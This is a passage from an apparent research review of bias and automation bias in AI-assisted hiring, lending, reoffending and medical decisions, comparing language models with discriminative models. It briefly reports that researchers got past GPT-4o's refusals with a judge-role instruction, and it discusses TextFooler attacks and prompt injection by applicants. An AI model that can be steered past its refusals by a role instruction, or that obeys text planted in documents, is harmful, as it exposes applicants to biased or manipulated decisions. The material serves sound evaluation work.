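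The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often people's choices did.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
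| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no clear racial preference when they had neutral AI advice or none. Their choices closely matched moderately biased recommendations, and they resisted severely biased ones only a little. Three of the comparisons between moderately biased advice and either neutral or no advice were not statistically significant, but the differences were all in the direction of the advice.

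The design made the bias very hard to notice. If a system picks two of four equally good candidates at random, both will come from the same group a third of the time. A pattern appears only over many decisions, but each participant saw severely biased advice once. Participants also had no reason to think the other candidates were better, so the experiment shows that people pass on a bias when the recommended candidates seem as good as the others. It doesn't show that they would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the simulated AI never recommended the unsuitable one. The researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 tasks in which people chose that candidate anyway, and another 429 because of a mistake in the recommendation rates.

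Distrusting the advice only partly protected people from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it matched racial stereotypes (White candidates for high-status jobs, others for low-status ones), but by 49% when it reversed them. These people may have recognised the stereotype and discounted it, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

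Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Taking the test first shifted choices away from the stereotype by about 13%, for example towards Black candidates for high-status jobs. The University of Washington described this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The overall effect also depended on the status of the job and not clearly on the AI's recommendations, so the test may have made choices less stereotyped without making people more resistant to the AI. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions.

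No language model took part in the screening, and the recommendations came without reasons. The finding therefore applies to any biased system that people believe is an AI, including a discriminative model. Most participants were not professional recruiters, but hiring experience made no detectable difference.

### Advice from discriminative models

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used real discriminative models, two classifiers trained to recognise a person's occupation from an online biography. One was a bag-of-words logistic regression, which uses the words in the text but ignores their order, and the other was a small neural network. Online workers saw eight biographies, four from a target occupation and four from a similar one, with equal numbers of women and men in each. They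 had to pick the four from the target occupation, either alone or with one model's recommendations.

People working alone found 52 to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. They found 61 to 70% with the neural network's advice and 66 to 75% with the bag-of-words model's advice. Each model alone found at least 78%. The advice improved people's choices, but they rejected so much good advice that they still did worse than the model alone in every occupation.

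The next table shows the gender gap in percentage points for three of the six occupations. A positive number means women were more likely than men to be picked.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words model alone | People with bag-of-words model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9 | +11 | +3 | +23 | +15 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7 | −3 | −16 | −16 |
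| Teacher | +10 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

People who worked with the bag-of-words model showed significant gaps for paralegals and surgeons, while those who worked with the neural network showed none in any occupation. Part of the paper's explanation is that the neural network is unbiased, but the paper's figures show significant gaps for that model in three of the six occupations. Random recommendations also produced a 13-point gap in favour of male surgeons, so the bag-of-words model's bias may not explain all of the surgeon result.

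When the models were wrong, 70 to 81% of people's choices matched the bag-of-words model's recommendations, compared with 50 to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model easier to understand, but they did not test this, and participants saw the recommendations without any explanation. If the pattern holds elsewhere, when an employer chooses logistic regression for its simplicity, recruiters may catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

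Professionals in a European Commission experiment followed advice much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times, and was paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed. Some received advice from a random forest, a non-generative model that combines many decision trees. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A "fair" version was given neither. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

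Even when the model rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The warning made no difference, as participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model, so a small influence on each decision was enough to reverse the bias.

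The task may explain the contrast with Wilson and colleagues' participants. The professionals stated their own preferences before seeing any advice and could compare applicants on a few listed characteristics. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A right to overrule the model is therefore of limited use if the employer's rules favour the same applicants as the model.

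### How an accurate model can make human bias worse

Replacing a biased model with a fair one does not remove the reviewer's own prejudice. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, shows mathematically that a more accurate model can increase the effect of that prejudice. In Khan's theory, a lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default with some random error. A loan officer adds a fixed penalty to the estimate for each minority applicant and refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off.

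Suppose an officer refuses applicants whose risk score is above 0.50 and, out of prejudice, adds 0.10 to the model's score for minority applicants. Two applicants, one White and one from a minority, each have a true risk of 0.45. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the officer refuses the minority applicant 69% of the time and the White applicant 31% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 0.02, the figures become 99% and 1%. The officer refuses the minority applicant more often because the more accurate model less often underestimates that applicant's risk by enough to offset the added 0.10.

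By contrast, greater accuracy closes the gap between two applicants with a true risk of 0.60, because the officer refuses both almost every time. So total discrimination can rise or fall depending on how many applicants are near the cut-off. Khan also assumes that the officer's prejudice stays the same when the model improves, but that may be true only for a while.

### From advice to a lasting bias

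Biased advice can also change how people judge later cases, even before they see any advice on those cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people first judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

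A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer before seeing the network's. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time. Their first answers also shifted toward "more sad", from 50% before they had seen any of the network's answers to an average of 56% while they were seeing them, reaching 61% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift, partly because those answers were less skewed and partly because people gave them less weight. When the researchers falsely labelled human answers as coming from an AI, participants changed their minds in 32% of disagreements, compared with 11% when they knew the answers were human.

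People may not realise how much a biased system affects them. In another experiment, participants estimated the share of dots moving to the right, with help from a biased, an accurate or a noisy algorithm. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally.

In a third experiment, on social judgements, participants chose which of six people, differing in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had shown White men in 85% of such pictures. Afterwards, they chose White men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no increase.

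These results suggest a loop in which biased decisions train a model, the model influences people, and their new decisions train the next model. Researchers have demonstrated only some of its links:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model trained on slightly biased answers becomes more biased than the people who gave them | Shown by Glickman and Sharot for judgements of faces |
| A biased model changes the decisions of people who see its advice | Shown by Wilson and colleagues, Peng and colleagues and Gaudeul and colleagues |
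| People become more biased in judgements they make before seeing the advice | Shown by Glickman and Sharot within one session; nobody tested whether it lasts |
| A model trained on those people's decisions becomes more biased still | Not tested in any of these experiments |

Roughly, bias grows over the whole loop when the network's amplification, multiplied by the fraction of its skew that people adopt, is more than 1. In the faces experiment, the network turned a 3-point skew into a 15-point one, multiplying it by about 5. The new participants then adopted about 0.4 of the network's skew. Because 5 × 0.4 = 2, the bias would double each round if both figures stayed the same. But the amplification might not stay the same, because it depended on inconsistent training answers. A network trained on correct answers with a consistent 3-point skew reproduced that skew exactly. The product would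 then be 0.4, and the bias would shrink.

The recommender at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, may have learned bias from recruiters. It suggests candidates to recruiters, and was trained on the responses of people whom recruiters had contacted. Kaya and Bogers (2026) found in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that it under-recommended women, and suspect that it learned this from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Jobindex did not retrain the recommender during the 27 months of the study, so the data can't show whether retraining would have increased the bias. The experiments with synthetic text suggest that this would depend on how the retraining worked.

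### What a written explanation adds

A language model can give reasons with its recommendation, and some of them are easy to check. If it writes that an applicant has nine years of payroll experience and the résumé says four, the recruiter can catch the mistake. Bias is harder to catch this way. The model can cite a real gap in a woman's experience when it recommends rejecting her, then recommend inviting a man with the same gap and praise something else about him. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own, and the recruiter would have to compare many files to see the inconsistency.

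Fluent writing may also worsen automation bias by making the model's answer seem more certain than its evidence supports. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that misleading explanations kept people's trust in wrong answers nearly as high as their trust in right ones. This shows that a persuasive explanation can hide an error, but not that language models cause more automation bias than systems that return only a score.

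Explanations from other kinds of AI have a mixed record too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An explanation should therefore help most when it points to a fact the reviewer can check quickly.

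### When people and models do better together

The most favourable field evidence comes from Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies. For each one, recruiters could look through the AI's recommendations before searching the database or skip them and search on their own. The search results hid names, photographs and gender. The table gives the ratio of women's selection rate to men's:

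| Who selected the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, highest-ranked candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, candidates taken from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, candidates found by later searching | 0.88 |

The group that recruiters chose from the AI's list was more balanced than the AI's own top candidates, so human review reduced the imbalance here. The claim that people and AI together were fairer than people alone is less certain, because recruiters decided when to use the list. The AI's top candidates were more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The difference between the two sets of vacancies could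 therefore explain much of the rise from 0.81 to 0.85.

The ratio also compares the selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the job, so a ratio nearer 1 does not prove that the choices were better. Kaya works for Jobindex.

Access to a good model has not reliably improved doctors' performance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement in patient-care tasks, and other work suggests larger gains when doctors are trained in AI or the system is part of a collaborative workflow.

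Doctors do not always copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

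*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) offers a theory of when a person should expect to gain from a model's advice. If the person knows exactly how reliable the model is, any new information in its prediction can help. In practice, people rarely know this, especially for a new task. Without that knowledge, they can still be sure of a gain if the model's predictions are related to the truth by at least a known amount and its errors are negatively correlated with their own, meaning the model tends to guess too high when they guess too low.

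The effect is easiest to see when a person simply averages their own estimate with the model's. If h and a are the typical sizes of the person's and the model's errors, and ρ is the correlation between them, the average squared error is:

(h² + a² + 2ρha) / 4

Suppose the model's errors are twice as large as the person's, so that h = 1 and a = 2, but the person doesn't know this. The average squared error is 0.75 if ρ is −0.5, which is better than the person's own 1, but it is 1.75 if ρ is +0.5, so the advice makes the person less accurate. When the errors are positively correlated, the person can still guarantee an improvement by giving the model a suitable weight, but only if the model is good enough and their own judgement poor enough. Byun and Wilder see this as a move towards automation, because the person gains mainly by relying on a model more accurate than they are.

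A recruiter who reads the same résumé as the model may well make similar mistakes, but one who has also interviewed the applicant has information the model lacks. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting questions and social science experiments and found that human and model errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

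## Language models compared with discriminative models

The argument against language models also depends on its fourth premise, that a discriminative model trained for the same task performs better or that people can check it better. The evidence for this premise is strongest for tasks with fixed fields and thousands of recorded outcomes, although discriminative models' lead in accuracy is smaller than published averages suggest. For free text the evidence is mixed, and some tasks have no discriminative model to compare against.

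### Predicting who will reoffend

In a 2024 experiment on reoffending, Mallari and colleagues used records of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each defendant already had a commercial risk score from COMPAS, on a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Twenty online workers had also judged each defendant from a short description, and their majority vote served as the human prediction. The researchers gave the same descriptions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, then compared all the predictions with arrest records for the following two years.

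According to those records, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended. COMPAS and the workers predicted reoffending about that often, but all three language models predicted it more often. The models overestimated reoffending most for Hispanic defendants. Black defendants still received the most "yes" verdicts, almost 50% more than White or Hispanic defendants, partly because more of them had a new arrest on record.

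The wording of the question does not seem to explain the excess, since the workers answered the same question without overestimating. It asked whether the person would commit another crime, which could lead to overestimates because the records show only arrests, and many crimes lead to no arrest.

On average, the language models' accuracy was less than 2% below that of COMPAS, although nobody had trained them for the task. Their verdicts matched the workers' in 83 to 87% of cases, but those of COMPAS in only 60 to 67%. Adding the COMPAS score to the prompt made the models more accurate and reduced their share of "yes" verdicts to below the true rate.

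The researchers also added photographs from a research database of faces. These showed other people with demographics similar to the defendant's, so they gave no information about the defendant. The models still gave fewer "yes" verdicts, and their accuracy mostly rose. A placeholder image and randomly chosen faces had similar effects, so the researchers concluded that including a photo mattered more than what it showed.

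Even that conclusion is uncertain. GPT-4o refused most requests with photos until the researchers added an instruction telling it that it was a judge. They used this instruction only in the photo tests, so it may have caused some of the change.

Telling the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore protected characteristics had equally unpredictable effects. Llama 3.2 gave so many fewer "yes" verdicts that its accuracy fell in almost every test. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same, while Mistral NeMo became less accurate for Black defendants. The prompt also increased refusals, which were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for White ones. A court that moves the cut-off on a risk score can calculate from past cases how many verdicts will change, but it has to run a language model again to find out how adding a sentence to the prompt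 changes the verdicts.

### Six tasks with fixed fields

In a newer comparison, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of court records and two other datasets to predict reoffending, credit-card default and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured bias by two characteristics in each dataset, chosen from sex, race and age, which made six tasks. The discriminative models were logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks, combined with eight methods for reducing bias. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, received 16 labelled examples in its prompt, chosen or altered in eight different ways to reduce bias.

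On average, the discriminative models had a 48% smaller statistical parity difference and a 60% smaller equal opportunity difference than the language models. Their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms (about 76% against 69%).

The task of predicting reoffending accounts for much of the fairness result. GPT-4o-mini's average equal opportunity difference between racial groups was 0.491 in that task, compared with 0.131 or less in the other five. Without that task, the reductions would be about 31% for parity and 35% for equal opportunity.

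The averages also include methods that can worsen a language model's results, such as label flipping, which reverses the outcomes of some examples in the prompt. The simplest version of each approach is therefore more informative than these averages. The table gives accuracy, followed by the size of the statistical parity difference.

| Task | Discriminative models, no bias correction | GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
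|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 84.9% / 0.181 | 76.8% / 0.262 | 87.1% / 0.168 |
| Reoffending, by race | 64.6% / 0.287 | 64.3% / 0.608 | 67.5% / 0.432 |
| Credit default, by sex | 81.3% / 0.021 | 77.9% / 0.087 | 82.1% / 0.013 |

In predicting reoffending, the prompted model was as accurate as the discriminative models, but its gap between racial groups was twice as large. The last column shows the same model after fine-tuning on all labelled training cases. It was more accurate than the average discriminative model on all three tasks, but its racial gap on the reoffending task was still much larger.

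Across all fine-tuned versions, including those trained on data adjusted to reduce bias, the language models did significantly better in 37.5% of the performance comparisons and in none of the fairness comparisons. Fine-tuning took about an hour and cost $8.32 per task and method. The researchers count this as a disadvantage, but the time and cost are too small to matter to most employers.

The accuracy advantage might disappear against stronger models. The study left out gradient-boosted trees, which dominate credit-scoring benchmarks, as Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. A language model fine-tuned on past cases to output one of two classes also fits the definition of a discriminative model. Its success is therefore better evidence of the value of labelled cases than of the value of prompting.

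GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran the income task with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The discriminative models were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. But the averages compared include results with label flipping, which reduced GPT-5's accuracy to 53.6% in one test. Without any examples, GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate, 1.6 points below the uncorrected discriminative models. Gemini reached 84.2% with 16 randomly chosen examples.

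The fairness gap did not close in the same way. GPT-5's parity difference between women and men was 0.262 without examples, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. The discriminative models averaged 0.181 without correction and 0.108 with it. The objection therefore holds for accuracy but not for fairness, at least for predicting income. The researchers did not test the stronger models on reoffending or credit, and all four now have successors.

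Earlier studies had reported better fairness for language models, partly because their test sets had equal numbers of high and low earners from each group. When Li, Zhang and colleagues switched from such a set to the natural mix, the average parity difference rose by 138%. Some of that rise would occur even with a perfect model, because men in the data earn more than women. The equal opportunity difference, which avoids this problem, hardly changed for sex (0.093 to 0.089) but nearly doubled for race (0.090 to 0.172).

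### Ranking and calibration

A lender usually needs a ranking or a probability, not just a yes or no. A common measure of ranking quality is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, with three open language models, using 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, each with 21 fields. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73. The language models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were prompted without examples, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Combining LightGBM with the best of them gave 0.70, lower than LightGBM alone. These language models were small, and the study doesn't show how a frontier model would do.

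A good ranking can come with bad probabilities. If a lender doubled the odds in every estimate, the order of the applicants and the AUC would stay the same, but the calibration would be wrong. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting cases into bins with similar predicted probabilities:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate in bin − average predicted probability in bin|

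Suppose a model gives each of 600 applicants a 0.60 probability of passing probation, and 360 of them pass. It gives each of another 400 a probability of 0.90, and 280 pass, a rate of 0.70. The error is 0 in the first bin and 0.20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. An employer that relied on the 0.90 estimate would expect 80 more successful hires than it got.

Little direct evidence shows how well calibrated language models are in high-stakes decisions. Mallari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cruz and colleagues, which found that language models' risk scores were not calibrated. Kasa and colleagues found that a discriminative text classifier trained from scratch was well calibrated on a five-class sentiment task, with either 128 training examples or thousands. Making the models larger left calibration unchanged or worsened it.

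Training on labelled cases doesn't guarantee calibration. Pratama and Tseng combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network to predict defaults among 32,581 loan applications. The combined model had an AUC of 0.954 but missed the calibration threshold the researchers had set.

Their treatment of rare outcomes may be part of the reason. About 22% of the loans ended in default, and the boosted trees gave each default 3.58 times the weight of a repaid loan. With such weights, a model learns to assign a probability of 50% to an applicant whose true risk is 22%. A later stage combined the models' outputs and may have corrected some of this overestimate. The lender could detect the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes, but an institution that prompts a language model because it has no outcome data can't.

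### Whether the stated reasons match the fields used

A logistic regression's weights show how it reached a prediction, but some discriminative models are more complex. AlMarri and colleagues describe LightGBM as transparent, yet they allowed it up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 end points each. To find out which fields mattered, they needed SHAP, which estimates how much each field contributed to a prediction. SHAP replaces fields with typical values in many combinations, records how the output changes and averages the changes for each field. The method also works on a language model, though it took about 440 queries per loan.

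The models relied on many of the same fields, especially the loan's risk grade and the borrower's income. But loan length was the third most important field for LightGBM, and it was at most about a third as important for each language model.

AlMarri and colleagues then prompted the language models to indicate whether each field made repayment more or less likely. All three indicated that a high debt-to-income ratio made it less likely, but high ratios raised Gemma 2 9B's predicted chance of repayment.

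The paper's abstract says that stated reasons "often fail to align" with the measured ones, but its analysis says that they often align, with notable exceptions. The paper discusses only two fields in detail, so neither description has much support. The question was also about loans in general, so the model's answers may reflect what it has learned about lending rather than how it judged a particular borrower.

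An accurate explanation of a discriminative model can still look wrong. In LightGBM, higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment, although lenders usually charge risky borrowers more. The language models linked higher rates to a lower chance of repayment, as a loan officer would expect. Methods for explaining discriminative models can also disagree. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important fields but ranked them quite differently. SHAP's results were also unstable for income, which raised applicants' predicted risk about as often as it lowered it.

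Some lenders may want a language model to turn such figures into a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng gave a 2.7-billion-parameter model the four main factors behind a prediction, with the direction of each. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as increasing the risk when, according to the figures, they reduced it. This was a single case with a very small model, but an applicant who received that explanation would try to fix the wrong things.

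Checking a model also requires access to it. COMPAS is proprietary, so defendants can't inspect its formula even if it is simple. Anyone can send test résumés to a commercial language model, as in the audit experiments, but the provider may later change the model. A stored discriminative model always returns the same score for the same fields, so an auditor with access can reproduce old decisions exactly.

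### Manipulating a discriminative model

Discriminative models that read text can be easy to fool. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) trained BERT, which reads a whole text and outputs a class, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was right 91.5% of the time. TextFooler, an attack program, then replaced words with synonyms, using the model's responses to find replacements that made it misclassify the sentence. Accuracy fell to 6.6%. Two newer models of the same kind, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fell from over 93% to 7.8% and 8.6%.

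Training BERT against small worst-case disturbances helped very little, raising its accuracy under attack to 8.7%. Making models less confident during training worked better. The researchers warn that extreme confidence can make a model seem more robust than it is. If a model always gives a probability near 0 or 1, an attacker can't see which changes bring it closer to a mistake, even though changes that cause mistakes still exist.

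Wang and Lin left out large language models because the small ones they tried were less accurate even without an attack, so the study can't show which type is harder to fool. An attack with TextFooler needs many queries, which a job applicant can rarely make, whereas a prompt injection can work on the first attempt. A discriminative classifier also has no instructions for an applicant to override.

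Fixed fields limit manipulation more strictly. For a logistic regression, an auditor can calculate the most that an applicant could gain:

largest rise in score = Σ |βᵢ| · rᵢ

Here βᵢ is the weight of field i, and rᵢ is how far the applicant could change that field without detection. Suppose the employer in the payroll example verifies certificates, and applicants can exaggerate their experience by at most two years. The largest rise is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. For an applicant with four years of experience and no certificate, this raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.45. If the cut-off is 0.50, exaggerating within this limit will not get the applicant an interview.

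This is a simple robustness certificate, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the verdict. It guarantees the verdict only if applicants can't make changes outside that set. If nobody checks employment dates and the same applicant claims nine years, the probability rises to 0.67.

A monotonic constraint guarantees that the output can move in only one direction as a field increases while the other fields stay the same. In gradient-boosted trees, the training software rejects any split that would break this rule. An employer could require that more experience never lowers a score, so applicants would gain nothing by hiding experience. A lender could have prevented LightGBM from counting a higher interest rate in an applicant's favor. But the constraint doesn't stop applicants from exaggerating in the direction that the model rewards. It also doesn't remove bias, because a rule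 that career gaps never raise a score can still disadvantage women if they have more gaps than men.

These guarantees are much harder to extend to free text, because nobody can rank every possible cover letter from weakest to strongest the way they can rank years of experience. One method that does provide certificates for text classifies many copies of a document, each with most of its words hidden, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a résumé has 400 words and each copy shows 20 of them at random. If an applicant replaces three words, about 14% of the copies will show at least one of the new words. The replacements can shift the vote by at most that much, so they can't overturn a majority above about 64%.

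The proof requires the classifier to judge the résumé from 20 words at a time, which probably makes it less accurate. The proof also doesn't cover an added paragraph, and a false qualification may need only three words. For images, such certificates cover small changes to the pixels but not a different photograph of the same person. The voting method uses only a model's outputs, so an institution could also apply it to a language model if it could afford the many extra queries.

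### A deployed hiring algorithm with adverse impact

Discriminative models have also produced large group differences in real use. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

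pymetrics did not use a language model for this. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The classifier returned a probability, and 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation. This is a discriminative model, although the paper doesn't name the algorithm. Its label was resemblance to current employees, not success in the job.

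Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But in 10.6% of positions, the rate for Black applicants was below four-fifths of the most favoured group's, and the difference was statistically significant. The same was true for Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the classifiers had recommended both groups at the most favoured group's rate, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications.

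The differences arose from how people played the games, even though the vendor had tried to remove bias from each model during training and the games did not openly ask about race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they underestimated the problem, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the analysis excluded positions where fewer than 30 did.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, goes further and states that such tools "increase racial bias". The data can't show an increase, because they don't include what the same employers would have done without the tool. They also don't show who would have done the job well, so nobody can calculate the equal opportunity difference. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said they don't yet know what causes the disparities or which kinds of algorithm produce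 them (Stanford University, 2026).

The study also found that the same people failed repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have failed all four. Even after accounting for different rejection rates between positions, the researchers found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them.

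Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But an applicant would need to submit about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Language models could also produce correlated rejections if many employers use the same one with similar instructions.

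### Generative classifiers and misleading cues

Generative classifiers, which model how the inputs of each class look, are another challenge to the premise. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared them with discriminative models on five tests in which a cue that worked in training became misleading. In one, the models had to tell land birds from water birds, and most training pictures showed the bird in its usual habitat. The table shows accuracy on the hardest cases in the four image tests.

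| Test | Discriminative model | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Birds in unusual surroundings | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour, worst-served group | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Later satellite images, worst-served region | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The researchers attribute the difference to training. A discriminative model can classify most training pictures correctly from the background alone. Once it does, those pictures produce almost no error, and further training on them changes the model little. A generative classifier has to account for the whole picture, so it must also learn what the bird looks like.

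Generative classifiers do not always have the advantage. On the fifth test, which used online comments, the generative classifier was right 79.8% of the time overall, compared with 90.6% for the discriminative one. In a simulation, the generative method did not rely on the misleading cue when the genuine one was reliable. But when the researchers made the genuine cue four times as noisy, logistic regression did better on both ordinary and difficult cases.

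More importantly for hiring or credit, prompted language models are unlikely to share this advantage, because they read the text before producing the answer. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same type of language model with the label before each comment and with the label after it. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 61.4% with the label first and 35.4% with the label last, even though both versions also learned to predict the text.

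Kasa and colleagues found a similar disadvantage with random noise. Among their largest models, the discriminative classifier's score fell by a tenth after 32% of the words were replaced, compared with 29% for a generative model with the label first and 22% with the label last. Both sets of experiments used small models trained from scratch, so the extensive pretraining of a commercial language model might change the result.

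### Tasks without a table of labelled cases

In every comparison so far, someone had already defined the question and collected the relevant facts. In a medical consultation, deciding which facts to collect is a large part of the doctor's job. A doctor who hears about a fever has to choose the next question or test from thousands of possibilities, and each result affects what to ask or test next. A discriminative model could estimate the risk of one disease from a completed form, but it couldn't conduct the consultation.

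Microsoft AI tested a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in a study published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's own account, reports that the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

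The study compared the system with physicians, so it doesn't show that language models beat discriminative ones. Simulated cases also leave out much of a real consultation, such as a patient who forgets a symptom. But the study does show that a system built on language models can do well at a high-stakes task for which logistic regression is not an alternative. Once the diagnosis narrows to a specific question, such as whether a patient needs a scan for a blood clot, a hospital with enough past cases could train a discriminative model and compare it with the system.

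### Where the premise holds

The case for discriminative models over language models is strongest when an institution repeatedly predicts one well-defined outcome, such as loan default, and has thousands of past cases. In the tests on credit and income, discriminative models were at least slightly more accurate than prompted language models and usually had smaller gaps between groups. The institution can also measure a discriminative model's calibration and limit how much an applicant can gain by lying. The accuracy advantage is less clear for predicting reoffending, where prompted models nearly matched discriminative ones, but GPT-4o-mini's racial gap on this task is a strong reason not to use it.

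A discriminative classifier that reads résumés or other free text won't follow instructions hidden in the text, but careful rewording can still change its output. Reducing the text to a few fields gives stronger guarantees against manipulation but discards information that may matter. A fine-tuned language model is a serious alternative if the employer has enough labelled cases. An employer that has hired only six payroll managers can't train or properly test either kind of model, and a prompted language model may look attractive simply because it still returns an answer.

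A discriminative model is easier to check than a language model if it is a logistic regression with published weights and verified fields, but not if it produces a secret score. The pymetrics study shows how long a problem can remain hidden when outsiders lack access. The vendor's researchers had pooled the results for all positions and found no difference large enough to prompt an investigation.

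## Correcting the model, designing the decision and meeting the law

An institution that uses a language model can try to correct the model's biases or limit what its output can affect. The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. This worked well in an early test but was much less reliable when researchers made the prompts more realistic.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

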